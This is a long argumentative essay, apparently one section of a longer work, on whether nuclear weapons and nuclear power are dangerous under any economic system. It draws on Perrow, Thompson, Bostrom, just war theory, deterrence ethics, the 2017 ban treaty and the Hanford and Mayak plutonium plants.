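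Perrow classed nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning as complex and tightly coupled systems. Chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are in the same class, but Perrow did not want to abolish them. Perrow's recommendations also depend on how many people an accident could kill and what it would cost to do without the system. On that basis, Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting some DNA research and marine transport, and improving the rest. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) returned to the question of which industrial systems should exist in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, and concluded that some are ["just too dangerous to exist"](Perrow).

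In that essay, Perrow also accepts that ownership matters. Private operators have a financial motive to resist regulation and often the political power to do it. In one of the essay's examples, the US senator Pete Domenici, who had received large donations from the industry, threatened to halve the nuclear regulator's budget unless it cut inspections, which it did. Perrow judges that Europe's mostly state-run reactors appear safer than private ones in the United States and Japan. The comparison is cautious and includes no figures, and the reactor at Chernobyl was state-owned. Even if the comparison is right, it means only that some owners have fewer accidents than others, and Perrow argues that no owner will avoid them entirely.

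Bicycle accidents would also happen under any economic system, so the case for abolishing a technology depends on how bad its worst accident would be, and it is much weaker for reactors than for weapons. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a teaching summary of Perrow's book, notes that he deliberately left out the harm fossil fuels do in normal operation because it isn't an accident. Yet air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting Chernobyl, and any decision to do without reactors has to include those deaths. No such comparison helps justify nuclear weapons, because an accident that started a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

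Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic about organisations. A group at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that both combined central discipline with local judgement and had very few serious accidents. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Perrow agrees that better organisation has made air traffic control simpler and less tightly coupled.

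Governments can also loosen the coupling of nuclear forces. A crew has very little time to discover a mistake if its missile can launch within minutes, but it has days if the warhead is stored far from the missile. Outside analysts believe that China stored most of its warheads this way for decades. The risk of accidental war therefore depends a good deal on how a state deploys its weapons, and both capitalist and socialist states can choose to deploy them cautiously.

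### Thompson, Williams and the momentum of weapons

The English historian E. P. Thompson, a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, thought the danger they posed was growing even when nothing went wrong. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980), he argued against fellow Marxists who treated the bomb as a mere thing and blamed the arms race on Western imperialism.

E. P. Thompson used "exterminism" to mean the features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards mass extermination, whether or not anybody intends that result. He traced it to the weapons system and the people who research, choose, build and guard the weapons and justify them to the public. He thought that both superpowers had such a system, and that each one's growth gave the other a reason to grow.

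Much of Thompson's evidence concerns timing. The American and Soviet arsenals held 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, although he thought both sides had had enough to deter each other some twenty years earlier. The arsenals kept growing during the détente of the 1970s. NATO presented its 1979 decision to put cruise missiles in Europe as a response to the Soviet SS-20 missile, but Thompson says the programme was under way before the West had heard of the SS-20. He also reports that one motive for Britain's £1,000 million upgrade of its Polaris warheads was to find work for the scientists at its weapons laboratory.

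Thompson agreed that lobbying by American arms firms contributed to the arms race. But the state was always the customer, and decisions about new weapons began in government offices rather than in the market. To explain the Soviet side, he imagined a badly run university whose engineering department chooses the vice-chancellor, takes most of the research money and packs every committee. Such a department would keep growing even without shareholders. Thompson thought bureaucracy and ideology drove the arms race more than profit did.

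The Welsh critic Raymond Williams replied in New Left Review, which had published Thompson's essay. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist, and Thompson had asked what sort of society the missile factories give us. Williams asked who "gave us" the factories. Governments had "consciously sought and developed" nuclear weapons. They used physics to build a bomb during a total war, when they were already burning whole cities with ordinary bombs and feared that the enemy might build one first.

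Thompson's and Williams's positions are more compatible than they look. Thompson accepted that every increase in the arsenals was somebody's choice, and wanted to know why those choices kept favoring larger arsenals. Williams better explains how the bomb began, while Thompson better explains why governments went on to build thousands more. Williams's reply also gives little support to the view that capitalism is to blame, because fear of a rival's bomb and a willingness to destroy cities explain both the American and the Soviet decisions.

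The American Marxist group Midnight Notes made a more orthodox objection in an essay from the early 1980s, which the website libcom posted in 2019. The group accused Thompson of forgetting to ask what the war industry does for capitalism. It argued that fear of the enemy lets governments suppress dissent and cut welfare, which leaves workers dependent on their wages. Military contracts, it said, then move tax money from the whole economy to a few large firms and the banks behind them. The group concluded that what Thompson saw as irrational was rational for the people in charge.

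This plausibly describes who gained from American military spending. It explains nuclear weapons less well, since tanks and fighter aircraft would serve the same functions, and it does very little to explain why the Soviet arsenal grew. It is also not quite fair to Thompson, since *Beyond the Cold War* (Thompson, 1982) described the Cold War as a habit sustained by the material interests of each side.

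Later events have weakened both arguments. Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades, and said he would be glad to see his analysis refuted. Instead the Cold War ended, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000. Weapons systems clearly had momentum, but political leaders could stop it when they wanted to. The United States dismantled most of its warheads while remaining capitalist, which counts against the view that profit determines how many there are. Midnight Notes could reply that the profit comes from missiles, submarines and bombers, all of which the United States is now spending heavily to replace.

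Thompson's claim that an arms race doesn't need the profit motive still holds, because the Soviet Union ran one without it. But his suggestion that the race was becoming irreversible has not held up.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Perrow and Thompson both wrote about weapons that only a state can build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could build them. He imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a bomb.

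Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that people could make with materials such as glass and batteries. If only one adult in a million would ever use it, a world with six billion adults would contain six thousand people who would. The method would not stay secret, because other physicists would eventually have the same idea. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informers. In Bostrom's *optimistic* version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance.

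In this world, the danger is the same whether shareholders or workers own the glass factory. Bostrom attributes it to what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. Governments can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group. No world authority can reliably settle matters that states consider vital to their security. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

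Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, a civilisation will almost certainly be devastated if it still has limited preventive policing, limited global governance and people with widely varying motives. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of half its economic output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

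Real nuclear bombs are hard to make, and only nine states have them. Another of Bostrom's scenarios, "safe first strike", is closer to their situation. If either of two hostile states could destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack, each would be tempted to strike first for fear of being attacked. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack, especially on submarines that were hard to find, and this reduced the temptation. If submarines had been easy to track, the Cold War would have been much more dangerous, even with the same governments and economic systems.

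In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody has produced data showing that mass harm is getting easier, and that extreme cases are a bad guide to policy. These are reasonable doubts about whether we live in a vulnerable world, and about giving governments more power in case we do. They don't affect the narrower point that a technology's danger can depend on governance and physical facts, and hardly at all on ownership.

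But Bostrom's argument also counts against the boldest claim about nuclear weapons, that they are dangerous under *any* system. Bostrom thinks that much stronger policing and effective world government could in principle make even a vulnerable world safe. Someone can accept this and still say that no economic system can make warheads safe by itself, since a world government could be capitalist or socialist.

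### A thesis that evidence can test

The claim that a technology is "dangerous under any system" is too vague to test, because almost everything is dangerous to some degree. A better version is that no feasible economic system would reduce the technology's risk to an acceptable level. One feasible system that did so would be enough to refute it.

"Feasible" means that people could set the system up and keep it going among real rivals. This excludes a world of saints, who could keep warheads safely under any economic system. People who say that only worldwide socialism would be a fair test would also have to explain how the world could get there, and why socialist states would then trust one another. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

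Risk is harder to measure, because the worst outcome has never happened. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year this comes to 63 percent over a century, and at 0.1 percent a year to about 10 percent. The world has had two or more nuclear-armed states for 77 years without a nuclear war. That is good evidence against an annual risk much above 4 percent, which would make 77 years without one very unlikely. But at 1 percent a year the chance of getting through those 77 years would be about 46 percent, so we can't tell from the record whether the risk is one that most people would find intolerable or far smaller. This is why historians pay so much attention to accidents and false alarms.

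Comparing the American and Soviet nuclear records can help test this view, but would not settle it. If capitalism were the source of the danger, the Soviet programme should have been much safer. If both were about equally dangerous, that prediction fails, but some third system might still do better. If one was clearly safer, ownership may matter, but the view is not refuted as long as the safer programme was still too dangerous.

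People will also disagree about *A*. Those who believe nuclear weapons have prevented another world war will accept more risk than those who don't. The thesis is therefore partly a moral claim, and history alone cannot prove it.

This view is plainly false of hospital isotope sources, which rich and poor countries with very different economies use every day with few deaths. It is probably also false of power reactors, at least if coal is the alternative, though Perrow would disagree. Plutonium recycling is harder to judge, because much depends on whether it helps more states get the bomb.

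Nuclear warheads are the best candidate for a technology that is dangerous under any economic system, and not only because they could do so much harm. Engineers can try to design a reactor that cannot release its radioactivity, and getting closer to that goal makes the reactor better. A state can lock its warheads away, guard them and keep very few, but it can't make them unusable and still threaten anyone with them. Having them therefore carries some risk of nuclear war, whoever owns the factories that make them.

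## Whether building and keeping nuclear weapons can be justified

The risk that nuclear weapons carry does not settle whether it is wrong to have them, because a danger can be worth accepting. Critics who call the weapons hard to justify place the burden of proof on the states that have them. Most people presume that killing is wrong but accept that a good enough reason can justify it, as when someone can survive an attack only by killing the attacker. The killer must give that reason, and a doubtful one is not enough. Critics apply the same standard to nuclear weapons because a state that keeps them is preparing to kill on an enormous scale.

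The burden of proof matters here because the evidence is poor. Even after eighty years without a nuclear war, the yearly risk of one is very uncertain. If those who defend nuclear weapons bear the burden, this uncertainty counts against the weapons. Defenders reply that disarming is risky too, and that anyone who proposes it should have to show that it is safe.

Defenders of nuclear weapons have a stronger case for keeping them than for building them, because a state that scraps its arsenal upsets a balance to which its rivals have adapted, while a state that has never had a bomb changes nothing by going without one. Someone could therefore think it was wrong to build the bomb but right to keep it for now. It is also possible to excuse the scientists of 1942, who feared a German bomb, and still condemn every government that has kept nuclear weapons since. Some defenders also point to the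 civilian spin-offs, but these help their case only if the benefits could not have come without the weapons.

### Just war theory and the use of the bomb

Just war theory sets out when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. Christian theologians began the tradition, and many secular philosophers and lawyers now share it. Nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with two of its rules. Discrimination forbids soldiers to attack civilians deliberately, and proportionality forbids them to cause harm they expect to be excessive compared with what they hope to achieve. Catholic teaching applies a similar test to the decision to go to war. According to the Catechism, as quoted in National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*, using arms must not cause "evils and disorders graver than the evil to be eliminated", and the power of modern weapons weighs heavily in that judgement.

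The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, small by later standards. By the end of 1945, it and the Nagasaki bomb had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians. The usual defence is that the bombings ended the war and so saved more lives than they took. When Oxford University gave President Truman an honorary degree in 1956, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She added that the Allies had created much of the supposed need for the bombings by insisting on unconditional surrender.

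A government could promise to aim only at missile silos and naval bases. Just war theorists sometimes excuse civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided the deaths are not a means to the attacker's goal and are not out of proportion to it. On this view the policy could satisfy the rule of discrimination, but the deaths might still be disproportionate. Many military targets lie near cities, and fallout drifts over people far from any target. Smoke from burning cities might do more harm by dimming the sun and ruining harvests. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Other researchers doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough to do this, but even a small fraction of that toll would be disproportionate to almost any war aim.

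The hardest case for critics of nuclear weapons is a small warhead used against a warship in mid-ocean, which might kill no civilians. Their best answer is that the other side would probably respond with nuclear weapons, and that nobody knows how to stop such an exchange. This is a sensible prediction about how governments behave, but it leaves open the possibility that some nuclear attack would be permissible.

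### The opinion of 1996

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Britain put the case of the warship to the court. The judges answered the Assembly's question in July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states.

The judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with the laws of war. They found, by eleven votes to three, that no treaty or custom banned the weapons completely. They split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not "conclude definitively" whether this would be lawful in an extreme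 case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

The tie makes the Court look more divided about nuclear weapons than it was. Three of the seven judges who voted against the text did so because they thought the weapons were unlawful without exception, so ten of the fourteen judges thought their use was at least generally unlawful.

The nuclear states say they would use the weapons only in extreme circumstances, so the question the Court left open, whether use would be lawful when a state's survival is at stake, matters most to them. But a state's survival is an odd moral test, because a state can end without its people dying. Czechoslovakia, for example, dissolved peacefully in 1993. A government that killed millions of foreigners to avoid being peacefully absorbed would have no excuse, whereas one trying to prevent the extermination of its people would at least have an argument.

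The judges also reasoned that threatening force is unlawful in any situation where using it would be. They then declined to rule on deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Nearly all the nuclear states say their weapons are for deterrence.

### The case for deterrence

Those who make the best case for nuclear weapons accept most of what just war theorists say about using them. They say that states keep the weapons so that nobody will use them or risk a large conventional war. In the 31 years up to 1945, the great powers fought two world wars, which killed roughly 80 million people. In the 81 years since, they have not fought a third, even though the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies for about half of that time. A leader who knows that a war could destroy the capital within an hour has a reason for caution that the rulers of 1914 lacked.

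Supporters add that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make a bomb. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen countries would have plans to rebuild them quickly. In a crisis, each would fear finishing second. Such a world might be less stable than one in which a few states have well-protected arsenals and know that they could not win a nuclear war.

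The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons kept the long peace between the superpowers. In 1988 he argued that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to deter both sides, which were also fairly content with what they had. He wrote that jumping from a fiftieth-floor window is a more horrible idea than jumping from the fifth floor, but people who are enjoying life do neither. Other possible causes of the peace include trade, alliances and the decline of empires. The weapons also caused some of the danger they are supposed to have contained, as in the Cuban crisis of 1962, which was a dispute over nuclear missiles.

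A calculation with invented numbers helps show how much the case for nuclear weapons depends on things nobody knows. Suppose that without the weapons the chance of another world war would be 1 percent a year, that it would kill 60 million people, and that the weapons cut the chance to 0.2 percent. They would then save 480,000 lives a year on average. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. On these figures, the weapons do more harm than good if they raise the yearly chance of nuclear war by more than 0.048 percentage points, or about one in 2,000. The historical record cannot rule out an increase twenty times as large or one far smaller.

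Philosophers who reasoned this way reached opposite conclusions. In 1982 Douglas Lackey compared the likely deaths under several American policies and argued that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Gregory Kavka replied that Lackey had underrated the danger that a disarmed country would face from attack or blackmail. Neither could measure the probabilities, so the answer depends a good deal on which side has the burden of proof. The historical evidence makes it plausible that nuclear weapons have prevented some wars, but it falls far short of proving that they have been worth the risk.

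### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Even if deterrence works, it seems to involve something wrong, because a threat to destroy cities is credible only if the people making it are ready to carry it out. Most moralists accept that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it. A man who firmly resolves to murder his neighbour if the neighbour ever sells his house is already guilty of something, even if the neighbour never sells.

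Kavka denied that this principle always holds. "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978) describes what he called a special deterrent situation, in which someone can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate, and the intention would very likely work. The attack and the retaliation would each cause enormous and roughly equal harm. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would only kill more innocent people.

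Three paradoxes follow if Kavka is right. It can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, because the intention itself has good effects and, if all goes well, nobody acts on it. But a rational and morally good person could not form that intention, knowing there would be no good reason to carry it out. Such a person might therefore have a duty to become worse, by becoming somebody who would retaliate.

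The second paradox is easier to see in a puzzle that Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money at midnight whether or not you later drink, so by the afternoon you would have no reason to drink. You know this in advance, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka here, arguing that if it is rational to adopt the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Few people want to extend his argument to a revenge attack that helps nobody.

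Governments can solve the practical problem without corrupting anyone in particular, by choosing officers who will obey a launch order and drilling them until obedience is routine. But the moral problem remains. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that the Western deterrent included an intention to kill innocent people in certain circumstances. They held that such an intention is always wrong, and that the West must give up its deterrent even if the Soviet Union then came to dominate it. Anyone who shares their premise has to accept this grave consequence, which Kavka's supporters think is a reason to doubt the premise.

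A government might avoid the wrongful intention by bluffing, and Britain's system would allow this. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else knows what the letters contain, so a prime minister who secretly ordered the commanders not to fire would deter an enemy just as well. Finnis and colleagues answered that the many people below who didn't know about the bluff would still have the wrongful intention. The crews have to be willing to fire, and voters who support the policy are supporting what they take to be a real threat.

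Critics also object that deterrence uses ordinary people as hostages. The American theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a town that ended reckless driving by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. The policy would work, and perhaps no baby would ever be hurt, but it would still be monstrous. Michael Walzer, a political theorist, replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the comparison leaves out how little deterrence interferes with its hostages. The people of Moscow and New York went to work and brought up their children as usual. This is true, and it explains why so few people feel wronged, but people can be exposed to a small risk of death without knowing it.

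Kavka's argument has the advantage of matching how most people judge threats that prevent great harm, but it doesn't justify any actual arsenal by itself. It requires, among other things, that the intention to retaliate is probably necessary for deterrence and very likely to succeed. Lackey and Mueller dispute both claims.

### Walzer's emergency and Nye's conditions

Walzer accepted that the threat is immoral but defended it. He argued that a community may break the rules that protect civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is close and unusually horrifying. His example is Britain when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany. He thought bombing German cities might have been excusable then, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Britain had other ways to win. He did not think this excused bombing Hiroshima.

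Walzer thought that nuclear weapons create a permanent emergency, because any state can face destruction at any moment. In a world of suspicious governments, there may be no practical alternative to threatening destruction in return. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," he wrote. He also thought that people who rely on such a threat must keep looking for a way to give it up.

Critics have found it hard to make sense of a permanent emergency, because an exception that never ends becomes the rule and because Walzer himself required the danger to be close. Any state can also use the argument. North Korea's government can claim, with some plausibility, that a much stronger enemy threatens its existence. If the argument excuses Britain and France, it seems to excuse North Korea too, and each new state that accepts it adds to the emergency that the others cite.

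In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration, tried to set out what keeping nuclear weapons responsibly would require. He judges policies by their motives, means and likely consequences together, and ends with five maxims. The first is that self-defence is a just but limited cause. The others are that governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, should minimise harm to innocent people, should reduce the risk of war in the near term, and should rely less on the weapons over time.

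Arithmetic gives some support to Nye's last maxim. Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African ambassador, told a United Nations conference in November 2026 that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever and never using them "defies credibility", as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. If the yearly risk of nuclear war never falls, Mabhongo is right, because even a small risk becomes a near certainty over enough years. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is only about 18 percent. Nye's defence therefore depends on the risk falling steadily.

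For some decades the nuclear states could claim to be improving because their arsenals were shrinking. That claim is weaker now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired, in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, told the same conference that the number of warheads would probably rise. A government that expands its arsenal can still appeal to deterrence, but it would find Nye's argument harder to use.

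### Forge's case against designing weapons

All of these arguments are about governments. Forge, whose definition of dual use treats every new weapon as a bad purpose, also has an argument about the people who design weapons. He starts from what he calls the means principle, that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to do harm unless the harm is justified. The principle applies even to a designer who only does calculations and never hurts anyone, because the purpose of a weapon is to kill people and destroy things.

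Much harm in war may be justified, so the principle alone does not condemn weapons research. But Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) points out that this research produces plans before it produces guns or bombs, and that plans do not wear out. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a one-armed catapult whose design is more than two thousand years old. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union, and lived to see it used to murder civilians. Designers cannot know who will use their work, or for what, so they cannot know that the harm will be justified.

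Forge tests the argument on a designer called J, whose country faces a wicked invader. If anyone may design weapons, J may. But J's plans will still exist after the invasion, and a later government may use them in a war that J would condemn. Forge thinks J can't avoid this problem by designing only defensive weapons, because no weapon is purely defensive. An aggressor also needs to defend itself against the victim's response, so a missile shield could protect a country that had struck first. Precise weapons can spare civilians, but they also help an attacker who wants to hit a hospital. Forge argues that designing a weapon only for deterrence doesn't help either, because deterrence is a relationship between particular states at a particular time, and the weapon can outlast it. The United States, for example, re-armed some of its nuclear cruise missiles with ordinary explosives and fired them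 in the Gulf wars.

Szilard is a real-life example of Forge's J. He pressed for research on the bomb because he feared that German scientists would make one first. By the time the bomb was ready, Germany had surrendered without ever coming close to building one. In June 1945 Szilard and other scientists signed the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The government did not take the advice. The spread of the design supports Forge even more strongly, since the Soviet Union tested a copy only four years later.

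Kenneth Kemp had defended the opposite view in 1994, in an essay describing scientific research for the military as a civic duty. The natural argument for Kemp's position is that if citizens may fight in a just war, other citizens may equip them, and it would be strange to admire the soldier and blame the engineer. Refusing to do military research can also harm other people. If British scientists had refused to work on radar in the 1930s, the country might have lost the air battles of 1940.

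Forge's point that weapons designers cannot know how their work will be used also applies to good uses. A design that aggressors obtain may equally help people who are resisting them, and Forge accepts for the sake of argument that the North Vietnamese were right to use Kalashnikov's rifle against the Americans. He could answer that hoping strangers will use a weapon well does not justify designing it. For rifles, this seems too strict to anyone who would have wanted the Allies to be armed. The objection to Forge is much weaker for nuclear warheads, because hardly any future use of them would satisfy the just war rules, and the only good they can be expected to do is to deter.

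Another objection is that somebody else would have designed the bomb anyway. That is probably true of the atomic bomb, since physicists in several countries had seen the possibility by 1940. This reduces the difference any one designer makes, but bringing a weapon forward by several years can matter a great deal during a war.

Forge's view has changed over time. His 2004 paper "The Morality of Weapons Research" argued that engineers have a duty not to provide the means to harm, but allowed that some circumstances could justify an exception. The 2007 essay advised young scientists to work on weapons only under an immediate threat of aggression, and to license their designs to the state until the threat had passed. His book *Designed to Kill* (2012) went further, arguing that weapons research is wrong and cannot be justified.

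The Manhattan Project shows why the exception was unstable. In 1942 it met the condition of an immediate threat about as well as any project could. When the German danger faded in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but the others stayed and the work continued. Licensing would not have helped much either. Szilard had patented the idea of the chain reaction in the 1930s and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but this did not stop others from discovering fission. Forge admitted that his scheme might sound utopian.

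His argument applies less to warheads that already exist, because keeping them requires no new designers. But the nuclear states are designing replacements, and the scientists working on these designs cannot claim, as Szilard could, that they expect the emergency to end.

### The treaty that bans them

In 2017 most of the world's governments tried to settle the matter by law. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits its members "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess or stockpile "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". It also bans using them or threatening to. The phrase about other devices covers peaceful nuclear explosives, and the words "under any circumstances" settle the question the Court left open in 1996, though only for states that join.

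Delegates adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, and it came into force in January 2021. It now has 75 member states and another 26 signatories that have not ratified it, together a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations (Landry, 2017, *122 countries adopt global treaty banning nuclear weapons*).

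Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", which the members blame for unacceptable risks.

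The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the treaty's adoption that they would never join. In a joint statement quoted in TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*, they complained that the treaty disregarded the realities of international security. They also credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. Their allies have given more specific reasons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, the Dutch delegates said that the treaty conflicted with their duties to NATO, contained unverifiable provisions, and might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced the bomb. At the members' first meeting, in 2022, a German diplomat pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and said that joining would conflict with NATO's reliance on nuclear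 deterrence.

The objection about verification is fair. The treaty's members have not yet chosen the authority that will check whether a state has dismantled its weapons, and no government will give up its last warhead on trust. The worry about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less convincing. In 1996 the Court's judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, and the last three Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences have ended without agreement.

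Membership in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) partly reflects interests. Most members never had nuclear weapons and do not rely on an ally's, so they give up little by renouncing them. South Africa is an exception, having built and then dismantled a small arsenal. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks, relies on American protection and has not joined. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, as still undecided. Support for the treaty from a majority of governments shows that defenders of deterrence have not persuaded the world, but it does not show that they are wrong.

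### Recent popes

The Catholic Church's position has moved in the same direction as the treaty. In 1982 Pope John Paul II said that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, which is close to Nye's view. In Hiroshima in 2019 Pope Francis called both using and possessing nuclear weapons immoral. His judgement rules out the deterrence that John Paul II had accepted, because a state must possess nuclear weapons to deter with them. Abouna's *The Magisterium of the Popes and nuclear weapons* (2026) collects the later statements.

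Leo XIV, who became pope in 2025, has continued this course. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, he said that nuclear deterrence rests on "fear and domination by force". A month later he urged the United States and Russia not to let their last arms treaty lapse without a successor. In May the Holy See Mission to the United Nations (2026) called on every state to join the prohibition treaty.

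Defenders of deterrence can agree with Leo that it rests on fear but reply that the fear is reasonable as long as rivals are armed. In November 2026 Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, a Vatican diplomat, argued that putting artificial intelligence into nuclear command systems leaves people less time to think. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* quotes his conclusion that this undermines the "rational calculation" on which deterrence depends. This objection is practical, so it would trouble Nye as well as the Vatican.

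The Vatican does not extend its condemnation to nuclear technology in general. Its delegation to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference reaffirmed the right of states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, according to BusinessDay's *Pope Leo urges the Church to bear witness to truth in charity*. Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes Leo's remark that nuclear energy must be "at the service of all". It also quotes his first encyclical, which says technology is never neutral because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This reasoning is closer to Marx's than to Winner's, since it attributes a technology's character to the people around it. Leo's predecessor, Francis, went further on warheads and condemned anyone's possession of them.

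## Whether the danger differed between the American and Soviet nuclear programmes

If capitalism is what makes nuclear technology dangerous, the Soviet programme should have been safer than the American one, because the Soviet Union had no shareholders, private arms firms or commercial electricity companies. Both countries made plutonium, built huge arsenals, watched for incoming missiles and ran power stations, so we can compare their records one activity at a time.

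The American government owned its weapons industry too. A 1946 law gave it a monopoly on plutonium and enriched uranium, and companies such as General Electric ran the factories under contract. Comparing the plutonium plants therefore means comparing two state-owned enterprises in very different societies. We can compare private American owners with Soviet ministries only in electricity generation.

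### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

Most American weapons plutonium came from Hanford. The Soviet Union made its first at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals that started up in 1948. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) describes it as apparently modelled on Hanford. Both plants had to store or dispose of the highly radioactive liquid left over from extracting the plutonium.

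Two units help compare the programmes. A curie measures how radioactive a quantity of material is, and one curie equals 37 billion atoms decaying every second. A millisievert measures the radiation dose a person receives, and most people get two or three a year from natural sources.

Hanford polluted the air most in its first years. The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Radiation Dose Estimates from Hanford Radioactive Material Releases to the Air* (1994) estimates that the plant released nearly 730,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1951, three-quarters of it by the end of 1945. The iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. An infant on the worst-placed farm in 1945 probably received about 192 rad to the thyroid (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), though the dose could have been anywhere from 45 to 824. By the usual weighting,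 that dose carries about the same overall risk as 80 millisieverts to the whole body. Nobody tested the milk, because scientists did not recognise this route of exposure until the mid-1950s.

In December 1949, in an experiment called the Green Run, Hanford's operators bypassed the filters and deliberately released at least 7,000 curies of iodine to see how it would spread. The government did not tell people living downwind about the plant's releases until 1986. Congress later ordered a study of thyroid disease, and researchers identified 5,199 people born near the site for it, according to the CDC's page *Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project (HEDR)*. The final report, in 2002, found no link between estimated dose and disease, although the dose estimates were so uncertain that the study could have missed a small effect.

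Mayak did its worst harm by contaminating the Techa river. *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008) estimates that the plant discharged over 100 petabecquerels, or at least 2.7 million curies, into the river, almost all of it between December 1949 and November 1951. Many of the 28,000 people in the riverside villages had no other good source of drinking water. In Metlino, seven kilometres downstream, the 1,200 inhabitants received an average of 1,400 millisieverts. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) reports that radiation sickness broke out in several villages. An early study of the exposed population found 37 cases of leukaemia where researchers expected between 14 and 23. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away, but only from 1953, after the residents had received most of their dose.

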